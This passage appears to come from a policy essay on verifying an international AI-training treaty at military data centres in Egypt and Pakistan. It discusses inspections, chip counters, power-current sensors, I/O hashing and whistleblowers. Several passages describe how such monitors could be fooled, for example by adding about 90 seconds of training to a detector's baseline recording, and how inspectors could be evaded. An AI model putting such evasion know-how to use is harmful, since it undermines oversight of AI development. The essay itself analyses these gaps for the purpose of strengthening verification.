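Under the draft treaty, Egypt would have 24 hours to open a suspected site. Foreign officials could watch the site during that time and search vehicles as they left. Without those searches, a few lorries could carry away 5,000 H100s, which fill about 625 servers weighing around 80 tonnes in total. Soldiers could erase the files much faster than they could move the servers, but finding unregistered chips at the site would be enough to prove a violation.

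Getting the inspection approved could be harder than carrying it out, because the United States and China must both agree. The United States gives Egypt's army about $1.3 billion in annual aid, and China is Pakistan's main arms supplier, so either might protect its partner. India could not force an inspection in Pakistan if China objected. By contrast, Brazilian and Argentine inspectors routinely visit each other's nuclear plants under ABACC.

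An army could also refuse to let inspectors in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that other governments could presume a violation if a country refuses to cooperate. This would discourage most refusals, but an army with a secret unrelated to AI on the same base might still prefer being accused to admitting inspectors.

### Devices that record what the chips do

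At a declared site, inspectors also need to know what happens between their visits. The most complete record would come from the chips. H100s already count their own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and an owner could falsify them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

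Some chips also have a secure area that can prove to outsiders which program ran. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), this method is fast but requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. An army that suspected an American chip had a back door would be unlikely to accept such proof or want the feature switched on in its command system.

A sensor outside the chip requires less trust. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test in which a probe clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 recorded its current for 23.4 hours. A program learned what permitted work looked like in these readings and flagged anything different. It caught all 188 complete episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

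The program is vulnerable because it learns its alarm level from a 28-minute recording. Kimpson found that adding about 90 seconds of AI training to that recording hid one kind of training run completely, and no alarm revealed the problem. Kimpson assumed that the operator could not touch the probe, but soldiers control the room on a military base. If officers made the recording themselves, much as Iranians took their own samples at Parchin, nobody could rely on it.

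The army would also have to show inspectors its ordinary work so that the program could learn it, and each new type of military software might set off alarms. Kimpson tested the method on one chip with a very small model, so it is unclear how well it would work on a cluster of 5,000.

A third kind of device would monitor the data centre's connections to the outside. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose one that computes a hash of everything that enters or leaves by wire. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The army would keep the data, but inspectors could later ask to have part of it checked at a secure facility, and the hash would show whether the army had changed it.

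This would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out over the network. An officer could still carry it out on a drive, so someone other than the army would have to search people at the door. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

### Reports by insiders

People who work at a site may reveal what sensors and satellites miss. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say the programmes' effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. A cluster of 5,000 chips might need only a few dozen staff, whom an army could choose for their loyalty.

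The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state can keep even a very large programme secret for years. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions, but they did not get a detailed account from a senior insider until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain.

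Scher and colleagues propose that governments offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and cancel any contract that forbids whistleblowers to speak. These protections work best for someone who has already left the country. A civilian technician who stayed in Egypt could be tried in a military court, because the constitution allows this for offences against military secrets. In Pakistan, an officer may not be free to leave, because the Chief of the Defense Forces can refuse the officer's resignation.

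The draft also provides for interviews with AI researchers, and their home government may supervise these to prevent misconduct by the interviewers. In a military-dominated state, this could put an officer in the room while a technician answered questions about the army. Inspectors would learn more if people could travel abroad with their families to be interviewed, though an army could refuse to let them go.

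### Running a model takes far fewer chips

These armies are most likely to get advanced AI by downloading it, and a limit on training does little to prevent that. OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, five times the proposed limit, but anyone can download the finished model and run it on a single H100 chip.

The difference is so large because training involves processing trillions of tokens, or pieces of words, and adjusting the model as it goes. To write a summary, the finished model only has to process the documents and its own answer. Suppose an intelligence office wants 10,000 summaries a day, each involving 5,000 tokens. Running gpt-oss-120b for this would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations a day. One H100 could do the work in less than two hours, even at a tenth of its top speed.

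The draft treaty does not require groups of up to 16 H100s to be registered, and a group of 16 has enough memory to run large models, including R1. An army could also use one to retrain a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of intercepted messages. This would take roughly two hours and about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, far below the level at which the draft requires approval.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can now stop people from using models that are already public. Their draft treaty is meant to prevent anyone from creating more dangerous models, and it could succeed even if armies kept using existing models to choose targets. It would therefore restrict Egypt's or Pakistan's army much less than it would restrict a company that makes frontier models.

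### Checking a promise of human control

Counting chips does not help inspectors check a promise that people will control weapons. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors enforced the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that arms control depends on physical measurements like this, which experts can check independently, and that there is no equivalent for detecting harmful AI behaviour in advance.

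Training leaves some physical evidence, such as chips, heat and electric current, but human control leaves almost none. Suppose Pakistan promises that an officer will review every target its software recommends. The computer draws the same power whether the officer studies a recommendation for ten minutes or approves it after two seconds. To check the promise, inspectors would have to examine the software, read the orders and watch officers at work. Even then, a technician could switch off the approval step after the inspectors left.

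Logs would help investigators check how much time officers had to review each target. An officer who approved 600 targets in an hour, for example, had an average of six seconds for each. The army could keep the log secret but give a foreign government a hash of it every day. After a disputed strike, it could show investigators the relevant entries and prove that nobody had changed them since. The hashes would not prove that the entries were true when written, or that the army kept only one log.

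A treaty should keep the promise to limit AI training separate from the promise to keep weapons under human control. Otherwise, inspectors could correctly report that a base had done no illegal training, and the public might conclude that people there controlled the weapons.

### Would managed access work at an AI site?

The draft treaty already includes a form of managed access. Military and other sensitive sites could have more automatic monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. This is a sensible concession to armies, but some of the devices it relies on are still years away.

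In the meantime, inspectors could use simpler arrangements:

| What inspectors need to know | What the army wants to protect | Possible arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| How many AI chips there are | The rest of the base | A separate building with its own entrance |
| Whether the chips can train a large model | Its data and software | Cables too slow for large-scale training |
| Whether unused chips stay off | The layout of the room | Seals, and cameras that show only the racks |

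Limiting the data centre to slow cables between chips is especially promising. Training a large model usually needs much faster connections than running one does, so inspectors could check the limit by examining the wiring, without seeing any data. The army could still run models and so would keep the use it probably values most, as Brazil's navy did when it accepted nuclear inspections. But better methods of training over slow connections would gradually weaken this safeguard.

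Buildings that hold both civilian and military systems are harder to inspect. If a hospital system and a military system use the same chips, the army could call the whole building sensitive, or hide its training among the hospital's work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests rerunning part of the declared work to see whether the result matches, but whoever reran military work would need access to secret data. Egypt could avoid the problem of shared buildings by putting civilian and military chips in separate ones, at some extra cost.

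If inspectors still cannot tell what the chips are doing, the draft requires the owner to switch them off. An army might accept this for a research cluster but would be unlikely to accept it for a system that tracks incoming missiles.

Companies as well as armies can oppose inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a system for checking compliance with the ban on biological weapons, because they feared for their trade secrets. The paper recommends inspecting only the largest AI clusters. That would make an agreement easier to reach, but it could exempt every military data centre in Egypt, Pakistan and Myanmar from inspection.

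### Is it easier when one commander decides?

Military dominance could make compliance easier, because a general who commands all the armed forces can order every base to register its chips without needing the consent of parliament or rival ministries. In Pakistan, the Chief of the Defense Forces could send that order to all three services in a day.

Libya is the best example for this argument. Muammar Gaddafi, an army officer who had seized power in a coup, announced in December 2003 that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Within a few months, American and British teams had removed the most important nuclear equipment. A democracy might have debated the decision for longer.

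Libya is also a good counterexample. After Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new government reported chemical weapons that he had never declared. International inspectors, who had been working in the country for years, confirmed the find in early 2012. Gaddafi's authority had made it easy both to hand over what he chose and to hide the rest.

A commander may also have less authority than it seems. Egypt's defence ministry, military companies and intelligence services have their own interests, and one of them could hide a small cluster from both the president and inspectors. If the commander does have full control, the agreement depends on that person's continued support. A successor could reverse the order, and training on 5,000 chips would exceed the limit in less than six days.
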